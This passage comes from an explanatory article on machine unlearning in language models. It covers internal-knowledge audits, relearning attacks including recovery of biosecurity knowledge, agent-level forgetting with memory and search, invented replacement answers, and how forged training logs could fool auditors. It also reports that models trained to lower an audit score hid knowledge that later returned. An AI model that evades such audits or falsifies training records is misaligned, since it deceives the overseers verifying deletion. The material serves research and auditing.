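A tester with access to the weights can look for the fact inside the model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them, and kept only the questions where the model's reply didn't give the name. They then translated the states of the model's middle and later layers into words, and checked whether any part of the name was among the top ten.

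If $A$ is the share of questions for which it was, their score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never learned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never learned}}}.$$

Suppose the name appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in a model that never learned it and 45% after unlearning. The score is then $(45-10)/(60-10) = 0.7$, so most of the internal access remains.

The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the never-trained one. Of the two methods that train a model to answer "I don't know", one had a median of 0.59 and the other 1.00, so the second had typically taught models to refuse without changing their internal access. NPO had a median of 0.00, though in other experiments knowledge removed with NPO has come back after retraining.

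Higher scores predicted faster and fuller recovery for a model as a whole, but not which facts would return. The audit can help the company choose an unlearning method, but it can't confirm that the model has forgotten the Norvik claim. The score also becomes unreliable when models are trained to lower it. When Song and colleagues did this, the audit detected less of the knowledge, but more of it came back after retraining.

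### Comparison with a retrained model

A model retrained without the fact is the best reference for all of these tests. If the model is an adapter, though, the company can deploy the retrained version and doesn't need the unlearned one. The comparison is more useful for choosing an unlearning method on a small model before using it on one that is too large to retrain.

Comparison with a retrained model also reveals excessive forgetting. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores models from 0 to 1, where a higher memorisation score means the model reproduces less of the forgotten data. On one TOFU test, a retrained Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.65 for memorisation, while a version unlearned with RMU scored 0.84. But RMU scored lower than retraining on privacy (0.71 compared with 1.00) and usefulness (0.36 compared with 0.61), so its higher memorisation score wasn't an improvement.

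Two models can differ even if they learned from the same data. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if the measured distance between their answers was at most 0.03. But models with the same training history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so the test would have wrongly counted them as different. A tester should train several models that never learned the fact and base the tolerance on how much their answers differ from one another. A close match still shows only that the models answer the tested questions similarly.

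### Methods that resist recovery

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. After ordinary NPO, the model answered 26% correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Three rounds of retraining on the forgotten material raised this to 51%, and retraining on 60 samples raised it to 63%. A model "immunized" against retraining still scored 26% after three rounds, so it strongly resisted this attack. A longer or different attack might succeed.

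Updating each weight matrix as a whole, instead of adjusting every number separately, can also help. Choi and colleagues found that less knowledge returned after retraining when they did this. On a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness, their best version of NPO reached 0.67 in one test, compared with 0.54 for NPO with the standard optimizer and 0.72 for full retraining. Another conventional optimizer reached 0.66, so much of that gain comes from the choice of optimizer.

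*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by matching unlearning methods on how much the models had forgotten before the relearning attack. Models trained with the paper's own method still recovered less of the forgotten information afterwards.

Xu and colleagues also found a case where limited retraining recovered little of the forgotten text. They used WAGLE, which selects the most influential weights to change, and accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But the unlearning also lowered accuracy on the text to keep by 14 points, and the test didn't include retraining on the forgotten text, the most effective attack in their other experiments.

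Several unlearning methods still work when the weights are rounded to lower precision. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the change in an adapter, making it large enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at 8 or 4 bits with its method. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised the unlearned model's score on one measure of remembered news from 19.4 to 28.8, which was still below the 35.4 scored at the same precision by a model retrained without the articles.

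A model can resist one attack without being equivalent to a model that never learned the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers work up to mid-2026, found that none of the method families it reviewed achieved this equivalence.

### Can Agents Truly Forget?

An agent can also look a fact up after its weights have lost it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, therefore define forgetting for the whole agent, which may answer from its weights, a stored memory or a search tool. They measure how well someone can recover the target facts by the most successful permitted route:

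$$\mathrm{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(x; c, \alpha))\right].$$

Here $c$ is the set of information sources available to agent $\mathcal{A}$, $\alpha$ is the strategy for questioning it, and $\tau$ is the record of everything the agent does in response to question $x$, including searches and changes to its memory. $S_f$ measures how much of the fact $\tau$ reveals. The agent has forgotten the fact if $\mathrm{Rec}_f$ is below a chosen limit and the agent's usefulness on other tasks has fallen by no more than a second limit.

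The researchers built a benchmark, AUBench, from TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. It uses Mem0 as the memory and includes a tool that searches a fixed set of web pages. They asked 200 questions about ten authors to be forgotten and 3,800 about the rest. To remove the ten authors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they applied each of three unlearning methods to both models. These were gradient difference, NPO, and a method they call KL, which applies gradient ascent to the forget set while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

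The score, token F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If both are ten words long and have five in common, the score is 50%. Each cell gives the score for the authors to forget, then for the authors to keep. Before unlearning, the scores were 49.8 / 50.2 for Llama and 43.6 / 43.4 for Qwen.

| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
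|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
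| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Results from testing the weights alone were a poor predictor of the complete agent's results. Of the three methods, KL gave Qwen the lowest forget score when Qwen answered from its weights alone, but the highest when it also had memory and search. Adding memory raised the forget score in five of the six cases.

The low scores with search mostly reflect damage, because scores also fell for authors the models were supposed to remember. With search alone, Qwen returned an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of questions. Llama almost always answered, but its answers were worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning left Llama's weights in conflict with the pages it found, though they didn't test this.

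The paper contradicts itself about why memory raised the forget scores. According to the text, memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but according to a figure caption, neither the memory nor the web pages contained any record of the forgotten authors. If the caption is right, the facts can't have come from memory.

The benchmark's design also includes an agent that never learned about the authors, but there are no results for it. One of Qwen's answers scored 22.5% without containing the facts in the reference answer, so an average of 16.8% may be no higher than an agent would score without knowing the facts. The tests used fixed instructions and always took the model's most likely words, so they don't measure the worst case in the definition.

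The same caption describes unlearning as replacing the target fact with an invented answer instead of a refusal. In the paper's example, the question was how the early life of an author called Raven Marais shaped their writing. The reference answer mentions a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. After NPO, Qwen described a childhood in both urban and rural areas. With memory it mentioned the zoologist mother, with search it described a different author, and with both it placed Marais in Bangkok.

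This is only one example, and the researchers didn't report how often the weights-only models invented answers or refused. They did find that agents with search alone never refused, and that agents with both search and memory refused at most 9.5% of the time. Invented answers are still plausible, because these methods make the right answer less likely without teaching the model what to answer instead.

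### Does a new false belief count as a correction?

A correction has to supply the right value, so an invented answer doesn't count. If the model forgets that Norvik failed its audit but starts blaming a third supplier, Brenner, it has only replaced one false belief with another. The new one may also be harder to notice, because nobody is looking for it.

Whether the deletion succeeded depends on how a model that never learned the fact would behave. That model might also invent an answer when asked which supplier failed, so one invented answer doesn't show that unlearning went wrong. The company should compare how often the two models invent answers. It should also check whether the unlearned model gives the same false answer when the question is reworded, and whether it acts on that answer, for example by avoiding Brenner when it orders gloves. If it does both and the never-learned model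 doesn't, unlearning has created a new belief.

For a privacy request, "I don't know" is a safer answer than an invented diagnosis, which may hide the real one but which someone could act on. Even a true replacement doesn't prove that the old belief is gone. The survey by Xu and colleagues treats an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remains of the old association.

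### Why final weights can't prove what data shaped them

Even if the model passes every test, a customer might still ask the company to prove that it trained the adapter without the Norvik note. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) argues that the weights can't prove this, because different data can produce the same weights.

Training usually changes the weights by the average gradient of a small batch of examples:

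$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{|b|}\sum_{x \in b} g(x).$$

Here $b$ is the batch, $g(x)$ is the gradient for example $x$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the model has a single weight. One batch contains the Norvik note, with a gradient of 6, and a delivery record, with a gradient of 2. Their average gradient is 4. Two other delivery records with gradients of 5 and 3 have the same average, so they would change the weight by the same amount.

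The company could train on the note and then write a log that lists the two delivery records. Anyone who checked the log by repeating the calculation would get the same weights. Real batches rarely match exactly, but different hardware gives slightly different results, so checkers usually have to allow small errors, which a forger can exploit.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined and audited as a procedure. Even a company that really did retrain can't prove it from its weights. Leak tests are still useful, because if a model can produce a patient's random record number, that is strong evidence that the number is in its weights, whatever is in the log. But with an exact match like the one above, the model behaves just as it would without the note, and the only question is whether the company told the truth about its procedure.

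The company can sign the log as training happens, giving an independent party a hash of each batch before using it and a hash of the weights after each step. It can't later swap the Norvik batch for another, because the hash wouldn't match. An auditor can rerun selected steps and check that the deployed weights are the ones in the log. This works only if the company started logging before training and the auditor has access to the data.

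A cryptographic proof can show that a stated program, run on a dataset with a stated hash, produced these weights, without revealing the dataset. Producing the proof takes far more computation than training, which makes it hard to use on large models. The proof can also show that the dataset lacked a particular record, but a reworded copy counts as a different record.

For a small adapter, the company can let an auditor repeat the retraining with the same starting weights, data order, random seeds and hardware. If the result matches exactly, the auditor knows that this data and procedure produce the deployed adapter. The auditor still has to read the training data for restatements of the claim, such as the order ban, and can't rule out that the company kept the old adapter.
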